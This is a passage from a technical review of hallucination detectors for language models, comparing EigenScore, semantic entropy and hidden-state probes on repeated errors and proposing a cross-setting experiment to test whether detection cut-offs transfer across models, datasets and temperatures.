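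In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, EigenScore's average AUROC rose slightly with the size of the Llama model, from 0.676 at 3B to 0.702 at 70B, although the table might lead one to expect a decline. If the shares of repeated errors on their questions were like those on TriviaQA, these errors would explain about a sixth of the shortfall from a perfect score on the 3B model, a third on the 8B model and just over half on the 70B model. EigenScore would then have become better at detecting the remaining errors, which would have offset the effect of the rise in $q$. Their benchmarks included mathematics and programming, so this calculation only illustrates how AUROC can stay stable when two changes have opposite effects on it.

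The choice of questions also affects $q$. Tan and colleagues describe a model that consistently names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but many websites make the same mistake. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions like this, so a high $q$ could help explain why EigenScore performed close to chance on that dataset with Qwen2.5 7B. Nobody has measured $q$ for that experiment, and confirming the cause of a repeated error would require access to the model's training data.

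### How other detectors cope

To compare detectors on the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only varying errors, each paired with correct answers. A judge model labelled correctness, and a manual check of 300 labels found one disagreement. The AUROCs below are averages over four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model) and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA:

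| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Average token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Semantic entropy falls from near the top of the table to below chance on self-consistent errors. This follows largely from how those errors are defined, because the researchers selected them for agreement at temperature 0.5 and then measured semantic entropy on ten answers at the same temperature. The other rows are more informative. Every type of detector does worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes still do much better than chance, so a single answer's hidden state contains some information about these errors that agreement between answers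 doesn't.

The experiment didn't include EigenScore, which might behave somewhat differently from semantic entropy. Self-consistent errors have the same meaning in every sample, but their wording can vary, and EigenScore rises with the number of wordings. That is why it flagged the wrong year in the question about the Latin mass, although nine of the ten answers agreed. This sensitivity to wording would help detect such errors only if models phrased repeated errors more variably than repeated correct answers.

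### Adding a second model's hidden states

Different models often repeat different wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B made 952 self-consistent errors on SciQ, and each of five other models shared between 13% and 29% of them, consistently giving the same wrong answer. On TriviaQA the overlap was only 5% to 14%.

Tan and colleagues used this in a cross-model probe. They feed the finished answer through a second model, called the verifier, and train one probe on the original model's hidden states and another on the verifier's. The final score is a weighted average:

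$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They choose $\lambda$ on validation data. For self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.807 to 0.864 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and from 0.749 to 0.828 when the question sets differed. For varying errors, the gain was about 0.03 in both cases.

An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues separates the contributions of the two models. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where its own probe scored 0.825:

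| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

With the large verifiers, nearly all the gain comes from the verifier. At $\lambda = 1$, the original model's hidden states have no effect. The small verifiers provide better evidence that two models' states complement each other, because the combination performs better than either probe alone.

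This remedy can't simply be added to a consistency score, because a second model that reads ten identical answers produces ten identical vectors. The cross-model probe works because it learns from labelled answers, so it has the same problems with new questions and models as other trained detectors. It also uses a second model as a verifier, and Orgad and colleagues' definition of the task excludes help from other models.

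### Errors despite knowledge

A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again with everyday introductions, such as a request for help with a school project. They counted an error as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong from correct answers. Across three certainty measures, six models and two question sets, 9% to 43% of these errors were certain.

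One measure of certainty was semantic entropy over ten answers at temperature 1. By this measure, 11% of Mistral-7B's errors on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions counted as certain. For the instruction-tuned version, the shares were 23% and 31%. These figures don't estimate $q$ for all errors, because they exclude questions the model can't answer and because "certain" doesn't require unanimous answers. The researchers also induced the errors with particular prompts, and errors in ordinary use may differ. Still, the rise after instruction tuning suggests that $q$ can differ between two versions of one model.

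When Simhi and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5 for the Mistral models, even more of the errors were certain. This is expected, since a lower temperature makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. If the wrong answer in the earlier two-answer example scored higher by 2, the model would give it in all ten samples with a probability of 28% at $T = 1$ and 83% at $T = 0.5$. So $q$ depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and an operator can lower it somewhat by raising the temperature, though correct answers will then vary more too.

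Rewording the question may also expose some repeated errors. On Natural Questions, the errors that a model made with high certainty, as measured by semantic entropy, overlapped by 13% to 27% between two prompts, compared with 4% to 10% for random selections of errors. The overlap is too large to be chance, but most high-certainty errors under one prompt were not high-certainty errors under the other. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, also report more than 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as the medical test Med-HALT. They conclude that existing techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". Using several prompts with EigenScore would require a new cut-off, because a different prompt changes the hidden states even when the answer is identical.

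### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests whether wrong answers become more alike when a model reasons before answering. The main comparison uses two Qwen3 models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 0.6. For questions with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. For example, if six answers are wrong, four of them "12" and two "15", that probability is $(4\cdot3 + 2\cdot1)/(6\cdot5)$, or 0.47.

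The average rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from a different and smaller set of questions. To allow for this, Althoubi compared only questions where each mode produced at least two wrong answers, and the increase remained in all nine comparisons with enough questions.

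As with larger models, there were fewer errors, but the remaining ones were more alike. This probably raises $q$ for detectors that compare final answers, although Althoubi didn't measure that share directly. Althoubi also found that, in the 8B model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens indicated a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A detector based on that signal would rank answers in the wrong order after a change of mode.

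### Clipping extreme values

Chen and colleagues recognised that EigenScore would miss repeated errors and added a step called feature clipping to address them. They observed that some entries of LLaMA-7B's hidden states in the second-to-last layer are extremely large or small, and they suggest that these values make the model overconfident. Clipping replaces any value $h$ outside a normal range with the nearest limit:

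$$h' = \min(\max(h, h_{\min}),\, h_{\max})$$

The limits come from a bank of 3,000 token vectors, which the method updates as it processes new text. For each position in the vector, the lowest and highest 0.2% of values in the bank count as extreme. That is only six values at each end, so a few unusual tokens can move a limit.

The second-to-last layer comes after the middle layer that EigenScore reads. Clipping therefore can't change the score of a given set of answers directly. It changes the probabilities of the next token, and so which answers the model samples. If it works as intended, a model that would have repeated one wrong answer will sometimes give another. These are the AUROCs with and without clipping, using embedding similarity as the correctness label:

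| Model and questions | EigenScore, no clipping | EigenScore, clipping | Lexical similarity, no clipping | Lexical similarity, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, CoQA | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.748 | 0.766 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OPT-6.7B, CoQA | 0.753 | 0.765 | 0.712 | 0.726 |
| OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.724 |

The gains are consistent but small, at most 1.2 points for EigenScore and 1.8 for lexical similarity. If the whole 1.2 points came from turning repeated errors into perfectly separated ones, $q$ would have fallen by only 2.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues didn't report repeated errors separately, so we can't tell whether this happened. Clipping might just have made all answers slightly more varied, and they didn't test whether a slightly higher temperature would do the same.

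The bank also creates a difficulty when the questions change, for example when a service switches from trivia to medical questions. At first the limits still come from trivia answers, and values that are normal in medical text may fall outside them. The method would then clip far more than 0.2% of values at each end, which could make correct answers more varied and cause false alarms. How long this lasts depends on answer length. If only answer tokens enter the bank, sampling ten five-token answers per question would replace its contents after 60 questions, while sampling ten 100-token summaries per question would replace them after three.

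Refilling the bank adapts the limits to the new domain, but it makes a question's score depend on which questions came before it. In a service that receives mixed requests, the same medical question could score differently after a run of trivia than after other medical questions, even with the same random seed. Chen and colleagues didn't test a switch between domains. An operator could check for this without correctness labels by running the same questions in two orders and comparing the scores. Freezing the bank would remove the dependence on order, but the limits would then fit only the domain that supplied the 3,000 vectors.

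## A test that would show whether the signals transfer

In none of the experiments so far have researchers chosen a cut-off for a hidden-state score in one setting and counted its errors in another where the model, questions and temperature all differ. Such a test would be affordable because most of the work is sampling answers from models with public weights, and researchers could then run every comparison on the saved scores.

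### Eighty settings

Testing four models on five question sets at four sampling temperatures would require 80 settings. With 1,000 questions per set and ten sampled answers per question, the experiment would need 800,000 answers. Wang and colleagues report an average of 9.5 seconds per question to generate ten answers and calculate the effective rank on a virtual GPU with 48 GB of memory. At that speed, running all 1,000 questions in each of the 80 settings would take 211 hours, or about nine days, on one such GPU. Larger models and longer answers would take more time.

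The test should include two sizes of model from one family and one model from each of two other families, to separate the effect of size from that of family. The datasets could be TriviaQA, SQuAD with its passages, BioASQ, AmbigQA (for questions with several valid answers) and CNN/DailyMail (for long answers). The temperatures could be 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, which Wang and colleagues tried on one model. The truncation rule should stay the same throughout.

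Changing one thing at a time from a single starting point would need only 11 settings, but it would miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that such effects matter, since SQuAD was EigenScore's best task on one model and its worst on another. Each of the 80 settings differs from 10 others in one respect, from 33 in two and from 36 in all three. Comparing these groups would show whether a cut-off that still works after each change separately also works when the changes are combined.

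Each model should write one judged answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, as in *The Illusion of Progress*. These 20,000 answers and their labels stay the same at all four sampling temperatures, so any change in AUROC must come from the scores. The models should then write judged answers at 0.5, 1 and 2, which adds 60,000 answers to label. The consistency scores don't depend on the judged answer, so they can be reused without sampling more answers. Keeping the scores fixed while the judged answers change measures how the temperature of the judged answers affects AUROC.

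### Choosing the cut-off in one setting and using it in another

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing a cut-off on TruthfulQA, where they report accuracy instead of AUROC. EigenScore classified 76.7% of answers correctly with five example prompts from the dataset, 79.5% with 20 and 81.3% with 50. They chose the cut-off by maximising a measure called the G-mean, as they did to get −1.74 for Natural Questions. This requires labelled answers, and they don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose the cut-off. If they used the test questions, the 81.3% comes from a cut-off chosen and scored on the same questions.

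Choosing the cut-off with hindsight probably helped only a little, because it is a single number fitted to several hundred questions. A more serious limitation is that even a proper split would have tested the cut-off only on other TruthfulQA questions. Chen and colleagues warn that a rival method, which trains 1,024 classifiers on TruthfulQA, may generalise poorly to other domains. The same doubt applies to their cut-off, though a single number can overfit far less.

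Examples printed by Wang and colleagues suggest that EigenScore cut-offs can fail when the model changes. Their scores are on an unexpected scale. With a regularisation constant of 0.001, an average of natural logarithms can't be below −6.9, but many of the printed scores are near −60. They were probably sums of ten logarithms instead of averages. If so, the score of −61.7 for ten identical answers from Llama-2 7B corresponds to −2.68 in Chen and colleagues' units, close to their −2.63 for ten identical answers from LLaMA-7B. These are four of the examples, all with ten answers at a temperature of 1:

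| Model | Sampled answers | Judged answer | EigenScore as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | "yuri gagarin" every time | Correct | −61.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | "french", "Quebec" and "constitution" | Correct | −51.3 |
| Mistral-7B | "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta" | Correct | −62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Five different answers | Wrong | −61.3 |

Mistral's five conflicting answers score almost the same as Llama's ten identical ones. A cut-off low enough to flag the Mistral error would also flag Llama's correct answer "french", which scores ten points higher. Chen and colleagues' cut-off of −1.74 is about −40 on this scale. In the twelve printed examples, that cut-off would flag one of the six wrong answers and none of the correct ones. We can't estimate an error rate from twelve hand-picked examples, but the experiment should count failures of this kind.

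Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another, even if the method is unsupervised. The experiment should extend this rule to models and temperatures. Researchers would use labels from source settings to choose the layer, number of answers, regularisation constant and cut-off, then apply these choices unchanged to a target setting. In the hardest test, the sources would differ from the target in all three of model, question set and temperature, which leaves 36 source settings for each target.

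The same questions appear with every model and temperature, so splitting the data only by setting would mean tuning and testing a detector on the same questions. To avoid this, researchers can divide each set of 1,000 questions in half, tune on one half in the source settings, and test on the other half in the target setting. They can then swap the halves and average the results, so that every question is used for testing.

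The test also needs to define "unchanged". Layer 16 is the middle of a 32-layer model but a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one, so the rule should specify the layer as a fraction of the model's depth. For EigenScore, the experiment should test the published constant of 0.001 and also a version that first scales every vector to length 1. If only the scaled version's cut-off transfers, differences in vector length were the main obstacle to transfer.

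### What to report for each transfer

The test needs to report AUROC in the target setting, along with the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers flagged) and the miss rate (the share of wrong answers passed) at the cut-off carried over from the source setting. A suitable starting point would be a cut-off that gives a 10% false-alarm rate in the source setting, so that the target rate can be compared with it.

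These rates can reveal weaknesses that AUROC hides. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025), lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.867 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-13B, but at a 10% false-alarm rate it caught only 30% of the questions labelled as hallucinated. Semantic entropy had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.928, but caught 81%. One possible reason for the gap is that many questions had the same lexical similarity, which would have left few usable cut-offs with a false-alarm rate near 10%.

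F1 is less suitable as the main measure because it depends on how common errors are. It combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, chose a cut-off in each of three domains and applied each one to all three. The cut-off chosen on open-domain questions had an F1 of 0.82 there, 0.85 on scientific questions and only 0.06 on a domain with very few hallucinations. But the highest hallucination rate among the domains was 37 times the lowest. A detector that flagged every answer, and so could not tell wrong answers from correct ones, would have an F1 of 0.85 if 74% of answers were wrong and 0.04 if 2% were.

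Comparing cut-offs on the same target domain avoids this problem. On open-domain questions, F1 fell from 0.82 with the domain's own cut-off to 0.41 with one from the domain where hallucinations were rare, and that loss comes from moving the cut-off. False-alarm and miss rates would also show which kind of error increased.

Each transfer test needs to compare the transferred cut-off with one chosen on the target's own labels. If both miss 65% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, the ranking is weak and a new cut-off won't help. A cut-off could easily transfer perfectly and still miss most errors. With an AUROC of 0.75 and bell-shaped scores of equal spread, a detector that flags 10% of correct answers misses about 63% of wrong ones.

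The last measure is the number of labelled target answers needed to correct the cut-off. Researchers can draw 10, 50, 100 or more answers from the tuning half, use them to reset the cut-off, and measure the error rates on the other half. They would repeat this many times with different draws and report the smallest number of answers that brings the false-alarm rate within five percentage points of the intended rate in 90% of draws.

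### Resetting the cut-off with conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a systematic way to choose a cut-off from a limited number of labels. It starts with $n$ questions that the model answered correctly, whose scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new question with score $t$, it computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge t\}}{1+n}$$

and flags the answer if $p$ is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration scores and a rate of 10%, it flags a new score if no more than nine of them are as high or higher. This means that the new score must rank among the top ten of the hundred.

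The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new answer is also correct and comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks. Its chance of being in the top ten is therefore 10%, or less if there are ties. The argument works with EigenScore, AvgWD or answer length because it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or even to detect hallucinations well.

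Li and colleagues use this method to combine four scores: semantic entropy, a variant of it, lexical similarity and a score based on a graph of similarities between answers. They calculate $p$ for each score. For a 10% false-alarm rate, leaving aside a small safety margin, they flag the question if the lowest $p$ is at most 0.012, the second-lowest at most 0.024, the third-lowest at most 0.036 or the highest at most 0.048. One extreme score is therefore enough to flag a question, and so are four moderately high ones. The limits are strict because using four scores would otherwise produce too many false alarms.

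They prove that, with a large enough calibration set, the combined detector's false-alarm rate will very probably stay below its limit. The required size doesn't depend on the model or dataset. But the proof assumes that the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The guarantee may therefore not hold if the calibration set comes from one model or dataset and the detector is used on another.

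Changing the model, questions or temperature can break that assumption. Suppose that correct answers have bell-shaped scores and that a higher temperature raises them all by half a standard deviation. A cut-off calibrated for 10% false alarms would then produce 22%, or 39% if the scores rose by a full standard deviation. More calibration questions from the old setting would not correct this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the old cut-off.

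Pooling several sources doesn't solve this either. A calibration set drawn equally from trivia and medical questions limits the average false-alarm rate on that mixture, but the rate could still be 2% on trivia and 18% on medicine. Li and colleagues pooled CoQA and TriviaQA and found that detection usually improved slightly. But the pool included questions from the dataset under test, so their experiment didn't test transfer to an unfamiliar dataset.

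Their experiments also don't test the guarantee directly, because they adjusted the detector's limits empirically to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. Their labels also make detection look easier than it is. A question counts as correct only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlap sufficiently with the reference, so answers to "correct" questions must also resemble one another. The label therefore partly measures consistency, which may help explain AUROCs as high as 0.966. A test of transfer should instead label a separate answer to each question by judging whether it is correct.

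Conformal calibration in the target setting makes it possible to predict how many labelled answers a new cut-off needs. With 99 correct answers and a limit of 10%, the actual false-alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another, usually between about 5% and 16%. With 999, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. Around 100 correct answers are therefore enough for the five-point tolerance proposed above, which means labelling about 200 answers if half are wrong. The method doesn't limit the miss rate, so a detector may meet the false-alarm limit while catching very few errors.

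### How small a difference the test can detect

With $n_w$ wrong answers, $n_c$ correct ones and an AUROC of $A$, a standard approximation for the standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w\,n_c}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For 500 wrong answers, 500 correct answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the result is 0.015. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.72 to 0.78. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the standard error would be about 0.03, so each question set should include enough errors for every model.

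In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, effective rank's average lead over EigenScore was only 0.002 to 0.006. If the two AUROCs were independent, their difference in a single setting would have a standard error of 0.022, far too large to detect such a lead. But the two scores use the same sampled answers and their errors tend to coincide, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference.

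Paired resampling gives an interval for the difference in AUROC between two scores measured on the same 1,000 questions. Researchers draw 1,000 questions at random from this set, allowing repeats, and keep both scores and the correctness label for each one. They calculate the difference between the two AUROCs on the new set and repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. When a question appears with several models or temperatures, all its results should stay together in each draw, because a hard question is often hard in every setting.

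If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of their difference falls to about 0.005. Reliably detecting a lead of 0.004 in one setting would still take around 12,000 questions. Averaging over the 20 combinations of model and question set would reduce the standard error to between 0.001 and 0.002, depending on how similarly the models behave on the same questions. The full experiment could detect a lead of 0.006 but might miss one of 0.002.

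Pairing doesn't help when two settings use different questions, so a fall in AUROC of less than about 0.04 from one question set to another could be chance. Adding questions also can't make up for having only four models, because resampling questions doesn't show how a fifth model would behave. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each held-out model and question set as well as the averages.

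### Baselines and labels

A consistency score can beat chance in all 80 settings even if its hidden states add nothing useful, so the test should compare it with baselines. The simplest are the length of the judged answer, the mean and spread of the sampled answers' lengths, and the number of distinct wordings among the sampled answers. The number of wordings is particularly important for EigenScore, which largely measures that number. The test should also include semantic entropy and the judged answer's average token probability. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend simple linear probes as a further comparison, which here would be trained on the source settings.

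The comparison with an external text encoder needs the most care. Researchers should scale the encoder's vectors and the model's hidden states to length 1, then apply the same formula to both. Any difference in detection must then come from the vectors themselves, not from the formula or the vectors' lengths. All the baselines should be tuned and transferred the same way as the consistency scores.

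Because ROUGE penalises long correct answers, a judge model should label the 80,000 judged answers, with people checking a sample. Even random mistakes by the judge could look like a failure to transfer. If it mislabels a share $e$ of wrong and correct answers alike, and the two groups are equally large, the measured AUROC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A-0.5)$$

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear to score 0.70 if the judge mislabeled 10% of answers. If the judge were perfect on trivia but had this error rate on medical questions, the detector's AUROC would appear to drop by 0.05 from trivia to medical questions.

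The human check therefore has to cover every model and question set. Randomly sampling 100 answers from each of the 20 combinations would give 2,000 answers, or 6,000 judgements with three annotators per answer. *The Illusion of Progress* chose disputed answers, which is an efficient way to compare two labelling methods, but a random sample is better for estimating the judge's overall error rate. If that rate is 5%, a sample of 100 answers gives a standard error of about two percentage points. Researchers should also check some answers generated at high temperatures, where unusual wording may cause the judge to make different mistakes.

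### Results that would count for and against transfer

Researchers should set the criteria before running the experiment, because otherwise almost any mix of results could look like partial success. The figures below are proposals for a general-purpose detector, and a medical service might want stricter ones.

| Kind of transfer | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The 95% interval for AUROC is entirely above 0.6 in at least 90% of held-out settings | The interval includes 0.5 in more than 10% of held-out settings |
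| Threshold | A 10% false-alarm rate stays between 5% and 15% in at least 90% of transfers, and the miss rate is within five points of that of a cut-off set on target labels | The false-alarm rate leaves that range, or the miss rate exceeds that margin, in more than 25% of transfers |
| Configuration | AUROC is on average within 0.01 of the best configuration chosen with target labels | The average loss is more than 0.03 |

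Results between these limits would be inconclusive for that kind of transfer. Researchers should apply the criteria separately to changes of model, questions and temperature, because a failure confined to one of these is easier to avoid. For example, Wang and colleagues' experiment on Mistral already casts doubt on ranking transfer to a temperature of 2, but this doesn't affect an operator who keeps the sampled answers at 0.5.

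The claim that hidden states themselves carry a transferable signal also requires the hidden-state score to beat answer length, the count of wordings and the encoder version on average across the held-out settings, with the paired interval entirely above zero. If the encoder version did equally well, disagreement between answers would still be a transferable sign of error, but there would be little reason to read the model's internal vectors.

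When AUROC falls, researchers should also check $q$, the share of wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. If AUROC falls about as much as the limit $1-q/2$ does, this suggests that repeated errors are the cause. If $q$ stays the same, they should look for the cause in the vectors, the layer or the variety of correct answers.
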